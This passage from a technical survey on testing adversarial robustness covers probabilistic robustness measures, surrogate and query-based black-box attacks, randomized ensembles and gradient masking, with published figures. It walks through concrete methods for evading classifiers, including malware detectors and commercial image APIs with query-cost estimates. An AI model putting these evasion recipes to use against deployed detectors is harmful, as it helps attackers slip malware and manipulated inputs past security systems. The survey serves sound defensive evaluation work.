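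Even $q=1000$ is a long way from the worst case in pixel space. PGD's 18.1 is only a lower bound on the highest loss, and it is already more than three times the 4.99 in the $q=1000$ column. Such a gap is possible because the space has 3,072 dimensions. The points that lie in the same half of the range as the highest-loss corner of the ℓ∞ ball in every dimension make up $2^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-925}$, of the ball. If the loss were at its maximum throughout that region and zero elsewhere, the measure at $q=1000$ would be only 12% of the maximum. Some of the gap may also come from the random walk, which can miss regions of high loss just as an attack can.

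The measure gets closer to the worst case when there are few dimensions. For flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, the ordinary network's loss at $q=1000$ was 4.89, while the highest losses encountered in the random walk averaged 5.63. This comparison favors the method because both numbers come from the same random walk. A grid search would have been a more independent check.

At any finite $q$, the q-norm differs from the worst-case loss and can only understate it. It is also hard to interpret. Robey, Chamon and colleagues, who propose the measure described next, point out that there is no clear relation between a value of $q$ and the kind of robustness it represents.

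### Robust to all but a small share of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a more direct rule. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an input as robust if the classifier is right on at least a share $1-\rho$ of random perturbations:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\Pr_{\delta}\left(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right)\ge1-\rho\right]$$

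A tester can estimate the inner probability by drawing perturbations and counting errors, but a small sample is unreliable if ρ is 0.01. An input with $p=0.02$ should fail, but in 100 draws it has a 40% chance of producing at most one error and passing.

An input that the classifier labels correctly at every permitted point passes the probabilistic test for any ρ, so probabilistic accuracy is at least as high as true robust accuracy and can be far higher. Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them with ε = 8/255. DALE, in the table, is another method that trains on adversarial examples.

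| Training | Unaltered | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 83.77% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their own method, in the last row, trains each network on the worst tail of its losses under random perturbations. At ρ = 0.01 it beats the best of the nine alternatives by 5.65 points (more than six, according to the paper's text) and keeps nearly all the accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD, however, it has the lowest accuracy of the ten. This network is probably the best choice for an operator worried about sensor noise, but it is a bad choice for one with an active opponent.

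The $\sqrt d$ gap explains how a network can score 88.55% on one measure and 0.71% on the other. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the perturbations are uniform over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions. Only 1% of the ball lies more than about 0.04ε from the centre in any given direction. A classifier therefore passes at ρ = 0.01 if the boundary is about 0.04ε away, but it passes the worst-case test only if the boundary is at least ε away.

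Robey and colleagues also prove a result about ρ for a simplified problem with two classes of normally distributed data. They compare the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the best classifier for unaltered data. For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error of the robust classifier shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but at ρ = 0 it does not. They present this as an advantage, since a classifier can be robust to almost all perturbations with little loss of accuracy. For testers, however, it is a warning that in high dimensions nearly all of the difference between the average and the worst case occurs at extremely small values of ρ. A measurement at ρ = 1% or even 0.01% may therefore be almost useless for judging the worst case.

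The choice of distribution matters here, as it did for random search. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues that testers rarely know the true distribution of the perturbations a classifier will meet, and proposes learning a conservative one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness for use in training.

### How typical is an adversarial example?

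Where those two measures start from random noise, *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* starts from an attack's output and asks how much of its surroundings is also adversarial. Take a successful perturbation $\delta$ and let $v$ be its direction, scaled to length 1. Draw noise $\xi$ from a normal distribution with mean $\kappa v$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and rescale it to the size of $\delta$. The *directional perturbation risk* is

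$$\mathcal{R}(\kappa)=\Pr_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\kappa v,I)}\left[f(x+\Pi_{r}(\xi))\ne y\right]$$

where $\Pi_r$ does the rescaling. At $\kappa=0$ the noise has no preferred direction. As κ increases, the noise concentrates around $v$, and the risk approaches the attack's own success rate.

In the linear example, the worst-case ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of 1.0. Noise of that length flips the label with probability $10^{-7}$ at $\kappa=0$, about 0.01 at $\kappa=3.2$, and close to 1 at $\kappa=10$.

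The paper proposes $\kappa^*=D^{1/4}$ as a reference value, where $D$ is the number of input values. That is 3.2 for the linear example, about 7 for CIFAR-10 and about 19 for ImageNet. For ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the results were:

| Attack | Images broken | Average risk at κ* | κ at which average risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 3.1% | 165 |
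| One signed gradient step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD found adversarial examples for every image, but mostly in very narrow regions of error. The one-step attack succeeded on fewer images but found wider regions. The third attack, which the paper introduces, does best on this measure because it averages gradients over points scattered around the current direction, which moves it towards broad regions of error.

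Rossolini, the paper's author, concludes that a weak attack can be more informative than a strong one about the risk from noise. That seems right, but it doesn't help determine which attack better estimates true robust accuracy. An adversarial example in a tiny region counts as much towards that estimate as one in a large region, and PGD found more adversarial examples. The κ-based risk also depends on the particular attack's output, so two attacks on the same classifier give different values. It neither approximates nor bounds the worst case.

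Noise at the reference value $\kappa^*$ is also less like random noise than *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* suggests. The paper justifies $\kappa^*$ partly by noting that the directional shift is small compared with the overall length of the noise, which is about 388 for ImageNet. But along $v$, unbiased noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 19.7 is nearly 20 standard deviations. Unbiased noise would point that far towards $v$ about once in $10^{86}$ draws. The paper's own measurements show that the risk at κ and the risk from unbiased noise rank images less similarly as κ grows. The PGD result is more striking in this light, because even noise shifted that far in the attack's direction caused an error only 3.1% of the time.

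## Attackers who do not know everything about the classifier

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters can search for adversarial examples on their own model, or send inputs to the real classifier and observe its outputs. If the classifier makes random choices, even an attacker who knows every parameter doesn't know what those choices will be.

### Attacking a surrogate

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study first published in 2013, ran the same attack at two levels of knowledge. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. They start from a malicious file and lower its malware score by gradient descent, staying within a fixed distance of the original. The limited-knowledge attacker has the features and the type of classifier, but neither the trained model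 nor its training data, and works as follows:

1. Collect files from the same source as the classifier's training data.
2. Send them to the classifier and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate model of the same type on these labels.
4. Run the same gradient descent, with the same distance limit, on the surrogate.
5. Submit the result to the real classifier.

They tested both attackers on detectors of malicious PDF files, using about 100 features that count keywords in the file. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attackers could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The surrogate was trained on just 100 files, a fifth as many as the target.

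An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always get a file past a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge was only slightly less likely to succeed. Using true labels instead of the target classifier's labels gave similar results, because the target classified almost every file correctly.

The limited-knowledge attacker in this test still knew a lot, since its features, model type and data source all matched the target's. The comparison is also less informative for neural networks, which seemed much more robust than the support vector machines even when the attacker had perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the network's score, where gradient descent stops after a few steps. When they added a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate files, evasion became more likely at both levels of knowledge.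 If both attackers use a search that stalls, a small gap between their results is weak evidence that knowledge hardly matters.

In the linear example from the first section, where the score is 0.49, a surrogate must have at least 75 of the 100 weight signs right for its attack to flip the label. The sizes of the surrogate's weights don't matter under an ℓ∞ limit. Suppose that each sign is right independently with the same probability:

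| Probability that a sign is right | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 91% |

A slightly better surrogate can therefore make a seemingly robust classifier look vulnerable. Attacking inputs further from the boundary requires a nearly perfect surrogate. If the score is 0.95, for example, the surrogate must get 98 signs right.

### Transfer between current image models

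In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues compared eight ways of making adversarial examples on one ImageNet classifier and trying them on others. They used 1,000 images and a nominal ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. These are the success rates of four attacks with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | ResNet-152 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
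|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 100.0% | 65.0% | 36.2% | 15.7% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 98.8% | 82.5% | 39.4% |
| BFA | 98.1% | 94.1% | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 100.0% | 96.3% | 91.4% | 71.3% |

GI-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradients, while P2FA and BFA are designed to disrupt its internal features. All four attacks fool ResNet-50 on nearly every image, but they succeed much less often on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a very different architecture. A tester who ran only GI-FGSM would conclude that the transformer withstands about 84% of attacks. None of these target networks had a defence, and a full-knowledge attack at this limit would presumably break almost every image, so most of that apparent robustness comes from the mismatch between surrogate and target.

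The choice of surrogate affects the success rate about as much as the choice of attack. BFA fools ViT-B/16 on 66.6% of images when the surrogate is ResNet-152 and on 30.4% when it is VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

The new attack encodes the image with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adjusts the code until the decoded picture has a high loss on the surrogate. The resulting changes are smooth and spread out, and Shaar and colleagues think that they exploit features that different architectures share. The attack penalises changes beyond 16/255 but doesn't forbid them, so some of its images may lie outside the perturbation set. This probably gives it a slight advantage in the comparison with the other attacks.

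A surrogate test represents the threat fairly if attackers can't get the model and have few chances to try again. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) considers five attackers of a linear Android malware detector, in order of increasing knowledge. The weakest doesn't modify the malware. The paper also tests malware altered with a commercial obfuscation tool that takes no account of the detector, which is a realistic example of what many malware authors do. But an attacker with good estimates of the detector's weights needs fewer changes, and a test with a poor surrogate can't show how few. Such a test is particularly misleading for a classifier built on a public model, because the attacker can start from a surrogate that is nearly a copy of the classifier.

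### Queries that return scores

An attacker who can send inputs to the classifier doesn't need a surrogate. If the classifier returns a score or probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw $n$ random directions $u_j$ from a normal distribution and query a point on either side of the current image $x$ in each direction:

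$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[P(x+\sigma u_j)-P(x-\sigma u_j)\right]u_j$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the attacker's target class, and σ sets how far apart the two points are. The sum weights each direction by how much it changes that probability. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

On the linear example, a query attacker can learn every weight exactly with 101 queries, one at the original input and one after changing each input in turn. An attacker who does this is a worst-case attacker. But 75 correct signs are enough to flip the label, and 46 random pairs, or 92 queries, give the attacker a roughly even chance of getting them. Easier inputs take even fewer queries. If the score were 0.25, the attacker would need only 63 correct signs, which takes about 11 pairs, or 22 queries.

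Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The attack was targeted, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image.

| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The information limits in this table match those of real services. Google's image-recognition service returned scores for only some of its top classes, and its photo app showed labels without scores. Another company charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500.

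### Queries that return only a label

With labels alone, most queries are uninformative, because a small change to an image usually leaves the label as it was. The exception is at the decision boundary, where a tiny change in any direction has about an even chance of flipping the label. HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack, therefore does most of its work there. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, describe its steps:

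1. Start from any image with a wrong label, however far it is from the original.
2. Use binary search on the line between that image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
3. Add small random changes to the boundary point and ask for a label each time. Add up the changes that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the right one. The total points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
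4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original.

They also derive how accurate the direction in step 3 is. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, a boundary that is flat nearby and $n$ labels in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions averages about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{d-1}{n}}}$$

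A cosine of 1 means the estimate is perfect, and a cosine of 0 means the estimated direction makes no progress. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), an attacker needs about 2,400 labels to reach a cosine of 0.1 and about 9,900 to reach 0.2. While the cosine is small, doubling it takes four times as many queries.

At the boundary, a label is almost as informative about direction as a score. In the linear example, an attacker needs about 71 labels for an even chance of getting 75 signs right, compared with 92 scores using the paired method. The label-only attacker needs extra queries because it must first find the boundary and then return to it after every step.

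The number of dimensions drives the cost, so recent attacks search a smaller space. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Khine, Li and colleagues run a boundary search on the compressed code of an autoencoder. They decode the altered code and the original code, take the difference between the two pictures, and add it to the real image. The table shows the median ℓ2 size of the change needed to produce any wrong label on ImageNet:

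| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 23.87 | 11.02 | 5.84 | 3.41 |
| ResNet-50 | Latent Geometric Chords | 4.54 | 2.53 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Vision transformer | HopSkipJump | 24.26 | 10.43 | 5.88 | 3.75 |
| Vision transformer | Latent Geometric Chords | 8.85 | 4.63 | 3.45 | 2.88 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | HopSkipJump | 18.00 | 13.13 | 10.98 | 8.71 |
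| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | Latent Geometric Chords | 2.64 | 2.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 |

If the perturbation limit is fixed at ε, an attack's success rate reaches 50% when its median perturbation size falls to ε. For ε = 3, the new attack breaks at least half the images on ResNet-50 within 2,500 queries, while HopSkipJump still breaks fewer than half after 10,000. A tester who stops at 1,000 queries would record a robust accuracy above 50% with either attack.

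The two attacks also rank the transformers differently. With HopSkipJump, the adversarially trained network looks more than twice as robust as the ordinary one, but with the new attack it looks considerably less robust. It would be very surprising if adversarial training had weakened the network. More likely, both attacks find adversarial examples much farther away than the nearest one, and the size of the gap varies by attack and network. A ranking based on one label-only attack is therefore hard to trust, even at 10,000 queries.

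### A lower bound on the number of queries

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* studies how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as a fully informed attacker would. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data.

The central argument is a count. Each query has two possible answers, so $q$ queries can have at most $2^q$ different outcomes, and the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans for altering inputs. Let $p_{\max}$ be the largest probability that any single plan works against a classifier trained on random data. If the attacker is to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, then

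$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p_{\max}}$$

For example, if no plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. This bound is very low, and because it depends only logarithmically on $p_{\max}$, it stays low unless $p_{\max}$ is astronomically small.

On a toy task with two parallel lines of points, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has an irregular boundary that depends on every example nearby. To get sufficiently close to the full-knowledge error, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. If the classifier is a straight line, the attacker can find its boundary with two binary searches, regardless of the amount of training data. For a simplified model of networks with squared activations, the paper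 proves a bound on the number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions $d$.

So a limit on queries can offer real protection, but these bounds guarantee little for practical image classifiers. Even a bound of exactly $d$ queries would require only 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, costing a few dollars at the prices above.

A query-limited test fairly describes the threat if the operator enforces the limit, for instance by charging for queries or blocking accounts that send many near-identical images. It overstates robustness if an attacker can open more accounts, or can do most of the search on a surrogate model and save the queries for the end. Newer attacks can also need fewer queries. Latent Geometric Chords needs less than a quarter as many as HopSkipJump against the same ResNet-50 classifier.

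### Why a query attack can beat a gradient attack

An attacker who knows everything about the classifier can also run any query attack, so extra knowledge never makes the best available attack weaker. But a gradient attack may still do worse than a query attack, because a gradient only describes how the loss changes near a single point, while a query attack can compare the classifier's outputs at points further apart.

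For the one-input classifier from the section on gradient attacks, the gradient at the original input leads away from the adversarial example. A query attacker can still find an error by comparing the scores at the two ends of the permitted range. The score is 0.1 at δ = 0.1 and −0.25 at δ = −0.1, and the second is already an error. If the attacker instead compares two points very close to the original input, the difference in scores only estimates the gradient, and the advantage disappears.

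Query attacks can also outperform gradient attacks in flat regions like those in the PDF detectors. The gradient there is close to zero, but comparing scores at points farther apart can still reveal a change, and a label-only attack starts at the boundary, so it never has to cross the flat region. AutoAttack includes the query-based Square Attack partly for this reason. If a query attack does better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack's search was poor, often because of gradient masking.

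### When the classifier makes random choices

Some defences add noise to each input or pick one of several networks at random each time they classify something. Write $f_r$ for the classifier after the random draw $r$. An attacker who knows only the distribution of the draws must choose one altered input before the draw happens:

$$R_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\Pr_r\left[f_r(x')=y_i\right]$$

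An attacker who knows the draw itself can choose a different input for each one:

$$R_{\text{draw}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f_r(x')=y_i]\right]$$

$R_{\text{draw}}$ can't exceed $R_{\text{dist}}$, and the difference can be large. Suppose a classifier tosses a coin to choose between two networks. Every input has an adversarial example for each network, but none that fools both. An attacker who knows only the distribution can fool only one of them, so the expected accuracy is 50%. An attacker who knows the result of the toss can always fool the chosen network, so the accuracy is zero.

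Randomness doesn't help against an attacker who knows the draw. $R_{\text{draw}}$ is the average of the individual networks' true robust accuracies, which can't exceed the highest of them, so the defender would do at least as well by always using the most robust network.

Carlini and colleagues let defenders keep fresh noise secret, so $R_{\text{dist}}$ is the right standard for a fully informed attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define robustness with the minimum inside the average, as in $R_{\text{draw}}$, although their attack has no access to the draw.

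$R_{\text{dist}}$ is a fair measure if the draws are unpredictable and each attempt counts separately, but a poor one if the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Someone who uploads the same altered file to the coin-tossing classifier five times gets past it at least once with probability $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. The classifier's chance of stopping all five attempts is therefore about 3%, which is much closer to the zero from $R_{\text{draw}}$ than to the 50% from $R_{\text{dist}}$.

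### Averaging gradients over the draws

A gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. The usual attack therefore tries to raise the average loss over all draws. With $L_r$ for the loss after draw $r$, it estimates the gradient from $K$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x,y)]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L_{r_k}(x,y)$$

Expectation over transformation averages the gradients from several random draws. Their random parts tend to cancel, leaving a direction that raises the loss for typical draws. Latent Transfer Attack uses this method, averaging over four random resizings and crops at each step so that its images still fool a target after preprocessing. If the classifier picks at random from a short list of networks, with known probabilities, the attacker can compute the average exactly.

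Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, used that exact version to test their own defence. They observe that an attack designed to fool one network often fails on a network trained to resist it. Mixing the two exposes the classifier to attacks on either network, but each attack works only some of the time. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven succeed after adversarial training, and an expected 6.5 succeed against an even mixture of the two.

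There is a proof that, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The proof assumes that the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. The usual worst-case attacker faces no such penalty, so the theorem suggests, but doesn't prove, that a mixture would also do better against that attacker.

Pinot and colleagues' practical method trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture uses the second network 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, they measured a robust accuracy of 55% for the mixture and 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Following the best advice of the time, they tested against an attacker who had full knowledge of both networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the averaged loss.

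### How the averaged attack overstated robustness

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on the averaged loss can fail even on linear classifiers. They call an attack *consistent* if it finds a permitted change that lowers the expected accuracy whenever such a change exists and every network in the ensemble labels the original input correctly. PGD on the averaged loss is inconsistent. For linear classifiers, the averaged gradient is a weighted sum of the individual weight vectors, so the attack targets a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

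For example, suppose a coin toss chooses between two linear classifiers, and the attacker can make changes of ℓ2 size up to 1. The first classifier's score depends only on the first input value, and the second's only on the second value. Both scores start at 0.9, and moving a value by 1 lowers the matching score by 1. If the attacker moves only the first value, by 1, the first score falls to −0.1, the first classifier fails, and the expected accuracy is 50%. But the averaged gradient is the same size for both values, so PGD moves each by 0.71. Both scores fall to 0.19, both labels stay correct, and the tester records 100% accuracy.

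More steps wouldn't fix this, because the attack maximizes the average cross-entropy loss, which is higher at the useless point (0.60) than at the successful one (0.54).

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most often. For each network, it finds the shortest direction to the decision boundary and moves the input far enough that way to fool the network, rescaling the total change to stay within the limit. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't go up. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers with two labels. For deep networks, ARC treats each network as linear near the current point and repeats the procedure in small steps.

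They trained ensembles with Pinot and colleagues' method and tested them under ℓ∞ limits of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Data and network | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, averaged gradients | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
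| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row of the table, the ensemble beats the single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack and loses to it under ARC. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the ensemble leads by 15 points under the averaged attack and trails by 5 under ARC. The comparison could be unfair because the table uses different attacks on the single network and the ensemble. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the ensemble used each network, running ARC throughout, and robust accuracy was highest when the ensemble always used the adversarially trained one.

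The standard ways of strengthening an attack didn't reveal the problem. On that ResNet-20 ensemble, accuracy was 62.95% under the attack with ten random restarts, slightly higher than the 61.10% under the plain version. Restarts find points with a higher average loss, but more networks don't necessarily fail at those points, as in the two-classifier example.

The overestimate was larger still for an ensemble of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the others. The ensemble kept 43.36% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. Fooling only one network on each image would have left about 67%, so ARC must often have found changes that fooled two or all three at once. Networks can therefore have adversarial examples in common even when attacks transfer poorly between them.

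These results contradict the claim that this training method produces good mixtures, but not the theorem that such mixtures exist. ARC's figures are themselves upper bounds on robustness, because a consistent attack isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging change and the proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

Randomness can defeat a query attack that doesn't account for it, without making the classifier any harder to fool. On MNIST, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomly changing 5% of the classifier's output labels made HopSkipJump's typical adversarial perturbation almost four times as large, since one wrong label can ruin a binary search. Their PopSkipJump attack estimates the noise near the decision boundary and makes as many extra queries as it needs, and the noise then had no effect on the size of its perturbations. Against several published randomised defences, PopSkipJump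 did as well as HopSkipJump did on the same networks with no defence.

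## Defences on which the two kinds of attack disagree

The randomised ensembles of the previous section looked robust because the attack used on them was bad at finding adversarial examples. Many other published defences have looked robust for the same reason, and some of them lost far more accuracy under a better attack. One defence for ImageNet classifiers kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but a better attack with the same perturbation limit reduced this to 0%. Measured robust accuracy can't be below the true figure, so the defence's true robust accuracy at that limit was also 0%.

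Adding a rounding layer to the linear classifier from the first section can produce such a gap. That classifier has 100 inputs, a score of 0.49 and a limit of ε = 0.1, and one signed gradient step flips its label. Suppose the new layer rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05, and the original inputs are already multiples of 0.05. Moving an input by a tiny amount no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A PGD attacker has no direction to follow, stays at the starting point, and reports the example as robust. But if the attacker moves every input by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction, each rounded value also moves by 0.1, and the score falls to −0.51, as it did without rounding. On a test set of such examples, the PGD attack would give a robust accuracy of 100%, although the true value is zero.

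### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts the causes of gradient masking into three types and gives a remedy for each. It uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than masking that a network learns in training.

*Shattered* gradients don't exist or point the wrong way. Rounding has this effect, as do JPEG compression and numerical problems such as the oversized logits described earlier. The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the troublesome part. If $g$ is a preprocessing step that changes its input only slightly, the attacker can pretend on the way back that it does nothing:

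$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, this recovers the classifier's weights, and one signed step then flips the label. Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker has to use the real defence on the forward pass. Using the smooth substitute on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

*Stochastic* gradients change with every random draw the defence makes. Suppose the useful part of the gradient has size 1 in each coordinate, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The sign of a gradient from one draw is then right 54% of the time. The attack in the linear example needs 75 correct signs out of 100, and an attacker using one draw would get them about once in 80,000 attempts. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws cuts the noise's standard deviation to 1 and makes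 84% of the signs right, so the attack succeeds more than 99% of the time.

*Vanishing or exploding* gradients come from defences that process the input in a long loop before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per iteration. A gradient that halves at each iteration becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent after 150 iterations, while one that is multiplied by 1.5 each time grows by a factor of 600 million after 50. The attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass, or avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that it would leave unchanged.

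### The re-evaluations of 2018

Athalye et al. and Uesato et al. independently re-tested recent defences at almost the same time. Athalye et al. tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without offering a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of these, six failed completely and one failed partly.

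The table lists the defences for which the two studies report accuracy both before and after. Uesato and colleagues re-ran the original type of attack under standardised conditions, so their "before" figures differ from the published ones.

| Defence | Data | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
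| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
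| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |

The denoising network, the ImageNet defence from the start of this section, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know which defence they faced. Its "white-box" test was in fact a surrogate attack, because it used adversarial examples made on the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so it didn't mask gradients. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.

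PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards something more typical of the training data. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because gradients vanish in the long purification process. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the gradient from the classifier's outputs, much like the score-based query attacks in the previous section, while Athalye and colleagues used BPDA. A related defence used the same kind of model to reject images with low likelihood under the model. It detected 99.7% of PGD's adversarial examples while rejecting 1% of ordinary images, but it detected none when the attacker added that likelihood to the loss.

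The original attack on random resizing and padding averaged over a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and its adversarial examples worked only on those. The defence's designers wrote that attacking a much larger set would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew fresh patterns during the attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

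Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, and its designers combined it with adversarial training. In the original test, adding the encoding improved accuracy by 30 points. Under a stronger attack, the combination kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The network had trained on examples from an attack that couldn't search properly through the encoding, so it learned to resist a weak attack.

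The defence that failed only partially was Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Some of those images are themselves adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defence would pass them to the classifier unchanged. The real version finds the nearest image only approximately, which happened to interfere with the attack, and accuracy fell only to 55%.

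Adversarial training on its own held up in both studies. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under their gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They had also guessed beforehand which defences would collapse, by asking whether each defence's original test would have found adversarial examples if there were any. Every defence they suspected did collapse. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the result suggests that a careful reader can often spot an unreliable figure without running any experiments.

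### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

After 2018 the obvious advice was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been through such a test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. For most of the thirteen, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model, which meant the defence had added no robustness.

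Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen papers that each illustrated a different idea, so their success against all thirteen defences can't be used to estimate the failure rate for published defences. But they settled on the list before attacking and reported every result. They also offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen. One group didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

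None of the attacks needed a new technique, and they were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The original attacks had failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Many papers reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Some attacked only part of the system, leaving out a preprocessing step. Others targeted many components when only one or two were responsible for the defence's effect, ran too few steps, or used gradients where a query attack would have worked better.

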